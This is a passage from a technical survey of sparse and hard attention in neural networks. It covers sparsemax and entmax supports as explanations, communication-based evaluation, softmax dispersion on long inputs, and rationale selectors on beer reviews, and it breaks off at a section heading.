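Suppose "slow" and "superb" both scored 2.3 in the film review, 1.2 above "ending". Because two words would be tied, sparsemax would return exactly (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) at any temperature up to twice that gap, or 2.4. At a temperature of 2.4, softmax would give "start" and "ending" together about a third of the weight. Even at a temperature of 0.1, it would give "ending" about three millionths.

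This result applies only to features whose scores tie exactly, which rarely happens. With the original scores, "superb" scores 0.5 higher than the next word, so sparsemax gives it all the weight at a temperature of 0.5 or below. At a temperature of 1 the support has two words, and at 2 it has three, with "ending" at 0.02. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as changing the temperature, so the number of words in the support depends on how large the network's scores grow in training.

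A penalty can produce the ties that real scores lack. Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, introduced TVMAX, a version of sparsemax for images that also charges for differences between neighbouring patches:

$$\mathrm{TVMAX}(z)=\arg\min_{p\in\Delta}\ \tfrac12\|p-z\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}|p_i-p_j|$$

When the penalty is strong enough, neighbouring weights become exactly equal. If three patches in a row score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, a penalty of $\lambda=0.2$ turns the sparsemax weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 into 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is a normalised mask. A slightly stronger penalty of $\lambda=0.25$ also raises the third patch's weight to 0.05, so the support includes all three patches.

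"Sparse and Structured Visual Attention" compares softmax, sparsemax and TVMAX, a variant of sparsemax that favours connected regions, in a system that answers questions about photographs. Using features from a grid of patches, the system answered 70.56 per cent of questions correctly with softmax, 70.40 with sparsemax and 70.70 with TVMAX. The paper also compares the system's attention with that of people, who had unblurred the parts of each photograph they needed to answer the question. The rank correlation was 0.33 for softmax, 0.32 for sparsemax and 0.37 for TVMAX. Exact zeros alone did not bring attention closer to human choices, but favouring connected regions helped a little. Agreement with people is evidence only that attention is plausible as an explanation.

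### Classifier, explainer and layperson

If the support is a good explanation, someone who sees only the selected words should be able to tell what the model predicted. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, tested this idea in an experiment with three parties. A classifier reads a text and makes a prediction. An explainer sends a message, an unordered set of words from the text. A layperson sees the message and guesses the classifier's prediction. The communication success rate is the share of texts for which the guess matches the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct.

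In the main experiment, the layperson is a linear model that counts words. Treviso and Martins kept it weak because a powerful model might succeed even with poor explanations. They trained a new layperson for each explainer. The messages contain no weights, so the layperson receives only the hard mask made from the attention.

They used four text classification datasets: SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews), AgNews (world and business news) and Yelp (reviews with one to five stars). In a fifth dataset, SNLI, the classifier reads a premise and a second sentence, and decides whether the premise implies the second sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The explainer selects words from the premise, and the layperson also sees the whole second sentence.

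The classifiers were recurrent networks with softmax, 1.5-entmax or sparsemax attention. The sparse versions were about as accurate as softmax. On IMDB, softmax scored 91.79 per cent, 1.5-entmax 91.72 and sparsemax 91.52, and on SNLI both sparse versions scored slightly higher than softmax.

For each sparse classifier, Treviso and Martins compared two ways of making the list, taking either the $k$ words with the largest weights or the whole support. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the average number of words in the support in brackets.

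| Dataset | Average length of text | $k$ | Sparsemax, top $k$ | Sparsemax, support | 1.5-entmax, top $k$ | 1.5-entmax, support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 5 | 85.23 | 85.23 (2.59) | 85.23 | 83.96 (4.65) |
| IMDB | 280 | 10 | 93.34 | 93.24 (12.94) | 93.32 | 92.55 (28.23) |
| AgNews | 38 | 10 | 95.92 | 95.92 (4.14) | 97.29 | 97.30 (5.65) |
| Yelp | 130 | 10 | 82.50 | 83.55 (23.86) | 82.20 | 81.38 (60.61) |
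| SNLI | 14 (premise) | 4 | 82.89 | 82.04 (8.27) | 80.23 | 77.25 (12.96) |

With sparsemax, the support did about as well as the top $k$ words. It was a point better on Yelp, where it used more than twice as many words, and nearly a point worse on SNLI, where it used twice as many. With 1.5-entmax, the support was worse on four datasets and equal on the fifth. Treviso and Martins conclude that the support is on par with top-$k$ lists and needs no preset length. This is fair for sparsemax but slightly overstates the results for 1.5-entmax.

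The sparsemax scores on SST and AgNews are probably identical because the two methods produced mostly identical messages. Treviso and Martins note that a top-k list is always contained in the support, so it can't include words with zero weight. When the support has fewer than $k$ words, the top-k list is the whole support. The support averaged 2.59 words on SST and 4.14 on AgNews, well below the values of $k$. AgNews is also an easy test, since ten randomly chosen words gave a success rate of 92.38 per cent.

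The average lengths also show that exact zeros may exclude very few words. On SNLI, the 1.5-entmax support averaged 13 words and the premise averaged 14, so the support included nearly the whole premise. On Yelp, it included nearly half the review. Sparsemax was much more selective on long texts, keeping about one word in twenty on IMDB, but it kept more than half of the premise on SNLI.

### Longer messages can fail

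As the number of words in the message, $k$, increased, the success rate on IMDB and SNLI rose at first and then fell. Treviso and Martins explain this by noting that an empty message carries no information about the classifier, and neither does a message that contains every word, because the layperson then has to classify the text alone.

They found the same pattern in machine translation, where the layperson had to guess the next German word from the translation so far and a few words chosen from the English source. With 1.5-entmax attention, the success rate rose from 22.31 per cent with no source words to 62.53 with one, then barely changed with more (63.48 with three and 62.69 with five).

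One of their examples shows how the support can mislead. The classifier classified a review of a comedy as positive. The top five sparsemax words were "funniest", "worth", "great", "catchy" and "wrong", and the layperson correctly guessed positive. The full support added seven more words, including "ruining", "not" and "pointless", and the layperson guessed negative. The reviewer had applied "ruining" and "pointless" to other films. The classifier gave the added words less weight than the first five, but the list makes all twelve look equally important.

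As with L2X, the choice of words can itself carry information. On SNLI, the layperson found the correct label 69.81 per cent of the time when given the whole premise and 74.76 per cent when given only the top four sparsemax words. It did better with less text because the classifier, which had access to the full input, had influenced which words were chosen.

In an extreme version, Treviso and Martins trained an explainer and a layperson together. When the explainer could always see the classifier's prediction, the success rate on IMDB validation reviews reached 99.92 per cent, but the explainer drew its messages from a much smaller set of words than any other method. To discourage the pair from developing a shared code, the researchers banned common words like "the" and reduced the explainer's access to the prediction to 20 per cent of cases by the end of training. The ordinary attention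 classifiers were never trained with a layperson, so they could not develop such a code. Their success rates still measure how informative the words are to someone else, not whether the classifier used only those words.

### People as laypersons

Treviso and Martins also asked people to play the layperson, using 200 documents from IMDB and 200 from SNLI. Two annotators worked on each dataset. They saw the selected words as a shuffled word cloud, along with the whole second sentence for SNLI, and guessed the label. They could also tick a box to say they were unsure.

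| Explanation | IMDB: words | IMDB: success | SNLI: words | SNLI: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, top $k$ | 5.0 | 89.25% | 4.0 | 72.00% |
| Sparsemax, top $k$ | 5.0 | 89.00% | 4.0 | 68.25% |
| Sparsemax, support | 12.8 | 87.75% | 8.0 | 72.25% |
| 1.5-entmax, top $k$ | 5.0 | 89.25% | 4.0 | 70.00% |
| 1.5-entmax, support | 27.2 | 86.50% | 12.9 | 75.25% |

On IMDB film reviews, people did slightly worse with the support than with five words. On SNLI they did better with the support, which often included most of the premise. Each rate is based on 400 judgements, so the sparsemax difference of 1.25 points on IMDB is five judgements, and the 4-point difference on SNLI is sixteen. Neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

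Longer lists also made the two annotators disagree more in one case, 1.5-entmax on IMDB, where they gave the same answer for 91 per cent of top-five lists and 80 per cent of support lists. On IMDB, the support methods did better than Bernoulli and HardKuma, two selectors that sample masks at random. On SNLI, HardKuma had the highest success rate of any attention or selection method, at 79.25 per cent, though it was explaining a different classifier.

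The jointly trained explainer beat the other explainers on IMDB, where people guessed the classifier's prediction 96.75 per cent of the time from an average of 2.7 words. On SNLI it did worst, with people guessing correctly 58.00 per cent of the time. The trained layperson guessed correctly on 93.50 per cent of the same SNLI documents, so the two networks had probably developed a code that people couldn't read.

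These experiments did not measure the soft-to-hard gap, because the classifier never made predictions with equal weights over its own support.

### A zero on a word's hidden state

Treviso and Martins argue that support selection is more faithful by construction, because the mechanism that produces the list also affects the prediction. This is true of the vectors that enter the average. But their classifiers, like most of those in the dispute over attention, mix the words in an encoder first. Their encoder reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each position, called a hidden state, can carry information about every word. A zero weight excludes the hidden state at a word's position, but the word can still affect the prediction through neighbouring hidden states.

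Suppose a review reads "not superb". After the network reads both words, the hidden state for "superb" may represent the whole phrase and have a strongly negative value. Sparsemax could then put all the weight on "superb" and none on "not". The verdict would be unfavourable and the reported list would contain only "superb", even though deleting "not" from the review would reverse the verdict.

One reply is to remove the encoder and apply sparsemax to vectors that each represent a single word. A zero would then exclude the word from the average, although it could still affect the other weights through the threshold if its score changed enough. The model would be less accurate on texts where context matters. Treviso and Martins' simple word-counting model gives a rough idea of how much accuracy would be lost. It scored 88.96 per cent on IMDB and 68.78 on Yelp, compared with 91.52 and 75.72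 for the recurrent classifier with sparsemax.

Another reply is that a hidden state may mostly represent its own word, in which case the list would still be approximately right. Measurements on trained networks can show whether it does.

### Testing whether sparse attention is more interpretable

Meister, Lazov and colleagues made such measurements in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). They trained recurrent networks and small two-layer transformers on IMDB, SST and the 20News newsgroup posts, using both softmax and sparsemax.

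First, they measured how widely the influence on each hidden state is spread over the input. They calculated how strongly each word affects the size of the hidden state, turned the results into a distribution and computed its entropy. They scaled the entropy so that 0 means one word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence. A low value would support the reply that each hidden state represents a single word.

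| Model | IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

An entropy of 0.91 in a 19-word sentence equals that of an even spread over about 15 words, and 0.72 in a 179-word review equals that of an even spread over about 42. Three hidden states with nonzero attention weight can therefore draw on much of the text, and sparsemax changed this very little.

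They then repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with gradients and deletions, for the hidden states as well as for the words. For the recurrent network on IMDB, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.98 for the hidden states and 0.31 for the words with sparsemax, compared with 0.77 and 0.36 with softmax. Sparsemax made attention a better guide to which hidden states mattered, but not to which words did.

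The 0.98 correlation is partly a result of the exact zeros. A hidden state with zero weight contributes nothing to the average, and a small change in its score doesn't alter the weights, so its gradient is also zero. The two rankings must therefore agree about every excluded state. This agreement confirms that the zeros are exact for the hidden states, where attention operates, and makes the low correlation for words more striking.

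Meister and colleagues also report that attention on IMDB agreed less with word importance as they increased sparsity. They controlled sparsity with sparsegen, a variant of sparsemax with a setting $\lambda$ below 1. In its basic form, sparsegen equals sparsemax at a temperature of $1-\lambda$, so raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer nonzero weights.

The gradient correlation for words was lower with sparsemax than with softmax in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. In the other two, both with the recurrent network, it stayed about the same on 20News and rose from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST. There is therefore stronger evidence that sparsity fails to improve explanations than that it makes them worse.

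A further test is hard to interpret. Meister and colleagues say that word importance became more evenly spread as they increased sparsity, but they cite negative correlations between $\lambda$ and the entropy, such as −0.935 for the recurrent network on IMDB. Since a larger $\lambda$ means more sparsity, a negative correlation would normally mean that importance became more concentrated. They may have transformed $\lambda$ before calculating the correlation, or the signs or the text may be wrong. The result can't be used as evidence for either side until someone resolves this discrepancy.

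Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may lead a network to move information between hidden states. If the network can pass on only a few hidden states, gathering evidence from the whole text into them can help its predictions. An experiment with altered attention shows that networks can do this. When Meister and colleagues forced attention in a trained recurrent network to differ greatly from the original, accuracy on IMDB fell to 76 per cent, but it returned to 90 per cent when they trained a new network to use equally different attention. However, the entropy of influence on each hidden state was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of six comparisons, so there is no sign that sparsemax increased the mixing.

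Meister and colleagues accept Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that gradients and deletions are not a ground truth for importance, and their results are also compatible with those of Treviso and Martins. A word can be a useful clue to the classifier's decision even if its hidden state carries evidence from forty other words. The layperson in the communication experiment learns from the clue and cannot check where the evidence came from.

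### Language models with few connections left

In the classifiers above, attention operates once, just before the prediction. A transformer language model has many layers, each with several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. Every head computes its own weights for each position in the text. If each position draws on itself and two others in every layer, as many as 3 positions can influence it after one layer, 9 after two and 81 after four. Four layers could therefore connect a position to every word of a 64-word passage, even though each support has only three members.

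Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, tried to reduce the number of connections directly. They added a random gate to every connection between two positions in trained language models. Each gate is either 0 or 1 and multiplies the usual softmax weight. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while limiting how much the model's prediction error can rise. Because the gated weights don't have to sum to one, a position can attend to no positions in a given head, whereas sparsemax must keep at least one connection.

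The method left 0.22 per cent of connections active in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 0.44 per cent in OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. Prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. Draye and colleagues report that imposing a top-k rule on a trained model immediately damages its performance. Their method introduces the zeros gradually, which gives the model time to reorganise around them.

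Even 0.22 per cent is a lot of connections to read. In a 64-token passage (tokens are words or parts of words), each GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible connections, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the percentage refers to these, between four and five remain in an average head, or roughly 660 across the model's 144 heads.

Draye and colleagues therefore use causal tests to find which of the remaining heads and connections matter for a particular task, rather than treating a head's support as an explanation. They replace each component's activity with its activity on an altered prompt and measure how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90 per cent of that preference in the sparse GPT-2, compared with 61 heads in the original. Across all their tasks, the sparse models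 needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

Exact zeros made a second kind of analysis much faster. A program that traces how one internal feature influences another has to calculate the contribution of every connection between them. A connection with a closed gate contributes exactly zero, so the program can skip it, which cut the time per prompt from several hours to several minutes. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

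This is a more modest use of the support than reading it as a list of reasons. A zero rules out one route through the network, and the causal tests then establish which of the remaining routes the model relied on. Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour". Other recent research on sparse attention has different aims. For example, *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) studies learning speed.

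*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says the limitation of this approach is that it requires fine-tuning a trained language model. Fine-tuning also means that the few remaining connections explain the new model rather than the original. The nine-head circuit does not describe how the original GPT-2 used 61 heads to copy letters.

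## Average-hard attention: how close softmax can come to a uniform choice

When several features tie for the highest score, sparsemax at a low enough temperature gives them equal weights and gives every other feature zero. Softmax always gives the other features some weight. Much of the theory of transformers nevertheless assumes attention that divides all its weight equally among the top-scoring features, which is called average-hard or saturated attention. How closely softmax can approach it depends on the scores, the temperature and the length of the input.

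### Sharing the weight among ties

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, define saturated attention by the maximal set $M$, the features tied for the highest score:

$$\alpha_i=\begin{cases}1/|M| & \text{if } i\in M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average-hard attention weights are the normalised mask of the maximal set. If only one feature has the top score, it gets all the weight, and if every feature ties, the weights are uniform over the whole input.

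Unique-hard attention always puts all the weight on one position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or the rightmost. If "slow" and "superb" tied for the top score in the film review, average-hard attention would return their average, 0.5. Unique-hard attention would return −2 if it took the leftmost word and 3 if it took the rightmost, so the verdict would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

Averaging over ties also lets a network count. To decide whether a binary string contains more ones than zeros, an attention head can give every position the same score and average the digits. An average above 0.5 means ones are in the majority. Merrill and colleagues use this task to show that saturated attention can do more than unique-hard attention, which cannot solve it for strings of every length.

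*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) gives an example where the tied set is itself a useful answer. A program searches for the shortest route between two towns that passes through one of 47 middle towns, and scores each middle town by minus the length of its route. At a high temperature, the average length is 7.4 roads, which no route has. At zero temperature, the program returns the shortest length, 6 roads, and the five middle towns whose routes have that length.

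### How much weight stays outside the tied set

Suppose $k$ of $n$ features tie for the top score and every other score is at least $g$ lower. At temperature $t$, each of the other features has at most $e^{-g/t}$ times the weight of a tied one. Together, the $n-k$ others therefore hold at most

$$\frac{(n-k)e^{-g/t}}{k+(n-k)e^{-g/t}}$$

of the total, which is Tzachristas and colleagues' guarantee for top-k masks with the temperature written out. The tied features have equal weights, so truncation is the only loss.

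Solving for the gap shows what it takes to keep the outside weight below a limit $\varepsilon$, even in the worst case:

$$\frac{g}{t}\ge\ln\frac{(n-k)(1-\varepsilon)}{k\,\varepsilon}$$

With four tied features and a limit of 1 per cent, $g/t$ must be about 10.1 for 1,000 features and 14.7 for 100,000. The requirement grows slowly, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, but a network that doesn't meet it loses its focus quickly. The last two columns below show the worst case for a head that keeps $g/t$ at 10.1:

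| Features | $g/t$ needed for 1% outside | Weight outside if $g/t$ stays at 10.1 | Truncation loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 12.4 | 9% | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 14.7 | 50% | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.0 | 91% | 3.48 |

The difficulty comes from selecting a fixed number of features from a growing input. If the tied set is always a tenth of the input, the ratio of other features to tied ones stays constant, and a $g/t$ of 6.8 is enough at any length. Softmax can therefore approximate a large mask that grows with the text more easily than the short list people usually want as an explanation.

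### Longer inputs spread the weight

A network could avoid this problem by making its scores larger on longer inputs. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that a standard transformer cannot do so indefinitely. They start with any set of scores that stays within a range of width $\delta$. The largest possible exponential is then $e^{\delta/t}$ times the smallest, so every weight satisfies

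$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/t}\le\alpha_i\le\frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/t}$$

With $\delta$ and $t$ fixed, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. Veličković and colleagues call this dispersion. Bounded logit attention avoids it only because its image map always has 49 cells.

Their main theorem shows that the scores in every layer of a transformer stay within a fixed range, whatever the length of the input. It assumes that the input vectors come from a finite set, such as a vocabulary of tokens, and that the feedforward layers, which process each position separately, are continuous functions. Such functions turn a bounded set of vectors into another bounded set, and attention only averages vectors, which cannot take them outside the range they already span. For any fixed temperature above zero, every weight in a head that attends to the whole input therefore falls below any chosen level once the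 input is long enough.

An explanation mask can stay the same while the model stops relying on the words it selects. For example, suppose a head gives four words of praise the same score and every other word a score 6 lower. Each word of praise has a value of 3, and each other word has −0.5.

| Words in the text | Weight on the four words | Pooled value with soft weights | Pooled value with the four-word mask |
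|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 2.97 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 1.66 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 2% | −0.44 | 3 |

The top-four rule returns the same words at every length. On the short text, those words summarise almost perfectly what the head passes on. On the longest text, the verdict is unfavourable, and replacing the soft weights with the mask would reverse it. A researcher who checked the mask only on short texts would find almost no soft-to-hard gap.

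### Finding the largest of 16,384 items

Veličković and colleagues tested dispersion with a small network that has one attention head. Each input was a set of items, and each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. It trained on sets of up to 16 items, then faced much larger ones without further training. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, including runs with a temperature adjustment that the researchers proposed:

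| Items | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

At the largest size, accuracy was close to 10 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. The researchers' images of the weights show attention spreading away from the correct item and becoming closer to uniform.

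Dispersion is probably not the only cause of this decline. With random priorities, the average difference between the two highest is $1/(n+1)$, which falls from about 0.06 for 16 items to 0.00006 for 16,384, so the network also has to distinguish ever closer values. *Attention at Absolute Zero* treats errors in the scores as a separate failure, called resolution, which remains even at zero temperature. The accuracy figures don't separate the effect of dispersion from that of resolution.

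The possibility of wrong scores is also why Veličković and colleagues did not set the temperature to zero. If the wrong item has the highest score, zero temperature gives it all the weight, whereas a moderate temperature leaves some on the right item. Their method computes the entropy of the weights and then uses a fitted formula to choose a temperature. It can lower the temperature but not raise it. They fitted the formula to inputs on which the right item did not have the highest score, using the temperature that gave the right item the most weight.

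The improvement was statistically significant from 64 items upwards, but it never exceeded four percentage points. The same adjustment did not work well when Veličković and colleagues added it to Gemma 2B, a Google language model, after training. Numbers in the test tasks often spanned several tokens, so a head needed to attend to more than one token, while the adjustment was designed to put all the weight on a single item. Fine-tuning Gemma with the adjustment improved its results on nearly all of the 30 algorithmic tasks. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc and accept that their theorem still applies to it.

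### Near-ties limit how far the temperature can fall

Lowering the temperature reduces truncation loss but increases flattening loss because, as in the film review, it makes the weights of selected features more unequal unless their scores are exactly tied. If two words differ in score by 0.1, the higher-scoring word has about 11 per cent more weight than the other at a temperature of 1, and 148 times as much at 0.02.

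A temperature can keep both losses small only if the selected scores are close together and the rest are far below them. Suppose the weights of four selected features must stay within 10 per cent of one another, with at most 1 per cent of the total weight on other features. To guarantee this with 1,000 features in total, the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one must be about 106 times the largest difference among the selected scores, and with 100,000 features about 154 times.

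Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, analyse how quickly the temperature should fall as inputs grow. They work with the inverse temperature, $1/t$, and count the features $N(u)$ whose scores lie within a distance $u$ of the top score, including the top feature itself. The critical scale is

$$\Lambda=\max_{u>0}\frac{\ln N(u)}{u}$$

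They prove that if the inverse temperature grows more slowly than $\Lambda$, the difference between the two largest weights tends to zero, and that if it grows faster, one feature ends up with all the weight. When all the competitors are at the same distance $g$, $\Lambda$ is $\ln n/g$, which supports the common practice of multiplying scores by the logarithm of the input length. Other arrangements of scores require slower or faster growth.

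For a uniform choice, however, separating the top features is undesirable. If the top two are only 0.01 apart, $\Lambda$ is at least $\ln 2/0.01$, or about 69. If the other 998 features are 1 below the top, an inverse temperature of 12 leaves only 0.3 per cent of the weight on them and keeps the weights of the top two within about 13 per cent of each other. Raising the inverse temperature well beyond 69 would leave a one-word mask. An exact tie makes $\Lambda$ infinite, and Hayase and Karakida treat that case separately.

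### What the simulations give up

Theorists have used average-hard attention to design transformers that match brackets, count symbols and run simple programs. Whether ordinary transformers can do the same depends on whether softmax can imitate average-hard attention at every input length with one set of parameters. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that it can under certain conditions.

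They start from an obstacle that Michael Hahn identified in 2020. Changing one symbol in an input of length $n$ can change a soft-attention transformer's output only by an amount proportional to $1/n$. This holds if the network uses ordinary softmax, its parameters do not depend on $n$, its position embeddings (vectors that encode where each token is) stay bounded, and its other operations cannot magnify small changes without limit. With average-hard attention, one symbol can change the output by a fixed amount at any input length. A soft-attention simulation that reproduces this effect must therefore break at least one of these conditions.

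Yang and colleagues either lower the temperature as the input grows or let the position embeddings grow. They give separate results for three groups of transformers:

| What softmax imitates | Conditions | What the simulation gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Masked unique-hard transformers, through formulas of temporal logic | Temperature of $1/n$, or a fixed temperature with position embeddings that grow like $n$ | A fixed temperature or bounded embeddings |
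| Formulas that count symbols | Temperature of $1/n$ with embeddings that grow like $n^2$, or a fixed temperature with embeddings that grow like $n^3$ | Bounded embeddings in both versions |
| Any average-hard transformer | A temperature somewhat below the smallest score gap at each length | A fixed temperature and exact agreement |

Yang and colleagues imitate unique-hard attention by adding to each score a small bonus that increases with position, so that the rightmost of any tied positions is selected. Neighbouring positions differ in this bonus by only $1/(2n)$, so the temperature has to fall in proportion to $1/n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) includes the same method among its standard techniques. The method selects only one of the tied positions, so it doesn't help someone who wants a mask with several features.

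The counting simulation does use a uniform choice. When all the scores are equal, softmax exactly averages the values at the visible positions, at any temperature. If the values are 1 where a condition holds and 0 elsewhere, the average is the fraction of positions that satisfy it. A second attention step converts this fraction into an approximate count, and a feedforward layer rounds the resulting comparison to an exact yes or no, which removes the small errors softmax introduces.

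A general average-hard transformer offers no such opportunity, because its intermediate values need not belong to a fixed list. Yang and colleagues instead keep all the parameters and replace average-hard attention with softmax at a low temperature. If $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the top score and any lower one, and each input vector starts with an error of at most $\epsilon$, they bound the error after one layer by

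$$K x\left(n e^{-\gamma/t}+\frac{x}{t}\,\epsilon\right)$$

where $K$ is a constant and $x$ is the largest entry in the network's initial vectors, or 1 if that is larger. The first term covers the weight that softmax leaves outside the tied set and shrinks as the temperature falls. The second term covers errors from earlier layers and grows as the temperature falls, because small errors turn exact ties into near-ties.

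With a suitable temperature, the final output can still come within $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any similar fraction of the original transformer's, but that temperature may have to be extremely low. Existing designs for one family of text-processing programs have gaps of about $1/n^3$, for which the theorem gives a temperature of about $1/(n^3\log n)$. At 1,000 tokens, that is around one ten-billionth, before allowing for a constant that can grow exponentially with the number of layers. These results show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

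### What trained models do

Merrill and colleagues cite earlier research showing that trained language models such as RoBERTa and T5 are approximately saturated. As a network's weights grow during training, its attention scores grow too, and its attention becomes sharper. But a saturated head can still spread its attention evenly over every token in the text, so approximate saturation does not imply that a head attends to only a few tokens.

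Veličković and colleagues measured the range of scores in Gemma's heads on a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. The average range was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. At a temperature of 1, a head with a range of 5.69 puts at least 77 per cent of its weight outside any four tokens, even if those four have the top score and all the others the lowest. A four-token mask would therefore omit most of such a head's attention weight.

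But the heads varied widely. In Gemma 7B, the narrowest range was 0.09, which makes the weights nearly uniform over the whole text, and the widest was 32.74. In Gemma 2B, the widest was 14.78, which is enough to keep 99.9 per cent of the weight on four tied tokens out of 4,000. If the range never exceeded 14.78, the theorem would guarantee that every weight was below 1 per cent only after about 260 million tokens. Dispersion is inevitable under the theorem's assumptions, but the sharpest heads may disperse only at text lengths that nobody uses.

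Hayase and Karakida later trained a small GPT model that learned a separate inverse temperature for each context length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned values grew roughly as $(\ln n)^{0.4}$ to $(\ln n)^{0.5}$, an increase of 23 to 29 per cent between 64 and 1,024 tokens. Keeping 99 per cent of the weight on four tied tokens would require an increase of 39 per cent in the worst case, if the score gap stayed the same. The model was trained to predict text, which did not require it to preserve such a mask. In a different test, an existing Qwen model was given texts longer than those it had trained on. Its predictions were best when the inverse temperature grew as $(\ln n)^2$ to $(\ln n)^{2.5}$.

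In *Learning to Focus*, Ram, Xia and Soatto (2025) compared fixed and learned temperatures in language models with 2.7 billion parameters. Reducing the temperature to 40 per cent of its usual value raised average accuracy on seven reasoning and language tests from 55.8 to 58.0 per cent. A version that computed each layer's temperature from its input scored 56.7 per cent and needed a lower limit on the temperature, because performance fell when attention became too sharp. The temperature that gives the best predictions can therefore be well above the one that would make the weights resemble a short mask.

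Dispersion also causes practical problems. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document as a collection grows to dispersion. It studies two remedies: making the softmax depend on the size of the collection, and shortlisting documents before the model reads them. A shortlist keeps $n$ small, but the final weights then give no information about the excluded documents.

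*SharpDraft* (2026) comes closest to controlling the total weight on the top $k$ tokens, which is the quantity that matters for a mask. It is designed to speed up text generation in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. As the text grows, it rescales the scores to keep that total near a reference level. If the total stayed constant, so would the truncation loss of a top-$k$ mask, although the weights within the mask could still become less equal.

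## Attention-to-rationale: one set of weights used as attention and as selection probabilities

A designer can pass only the selected features to the predictor, both during and after training, instead of trying to make softmax weights resemble a mask. Researchers who build such systems call the selected part of a text its rationale. Attention-to-rationale (A2R), a method from 2021, predicts from a hard mask but trains the selector through soft attention, using one set of weights for both. It developed from earlier selectors that used no attention.

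### A coin flip for each word

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the basic design. Its selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being selected. The model then makes an independent Bernoulli choice for each word and passes only the selected words to the predictor. In a second version, a recurrent network also takes earlier choices into account, which helps it select phrases.

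Training minimises the average, over the masks that the selector might draw, of the cost

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

where $z_t$ is 1 if the mask keeps word $t$ and 0 if it does not. The middle term charges for every selected word, and the last term charges for every switch between selected and unselected words. In the film review, the masks for "slow, superb" and "superb, ending" both keep two words, but the first switches three times and the second once. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$, so the penalty on the scattered mask is twice as large.

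A text of 100 words has $2^{100}$ possible masks, too many to average over. The training program instead draws a few masks and uses the identity

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)]=\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla\log p(z)]$$

where the gradient is for the selector's parameters. Masks that turn out to be costly become less probable relative to cheaper ones. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it depends on which masks the program happened to draw.

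Lei and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews, in which drinkers rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth) separately. For 994 reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss each aspect. The researchers compared their selectors with an attention model, taking the words with the largest weights until the lists were about the same length. Precision is the percentage of selected words that fall within the right sentences:

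| Method | Appearance (13–14% of words) | Smell (7%) | Palate (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, largest weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent coin flips | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent selector | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The learned selections were clearly better, but the comparison favours them. Their penalty on switching encourages runs of neighbouring words, which tend to stay within one sentence, and the attention model had no such penalty. The scores also measure agreement with annotators, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

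### HardKuma: exact zeros and ones with a usable gradient

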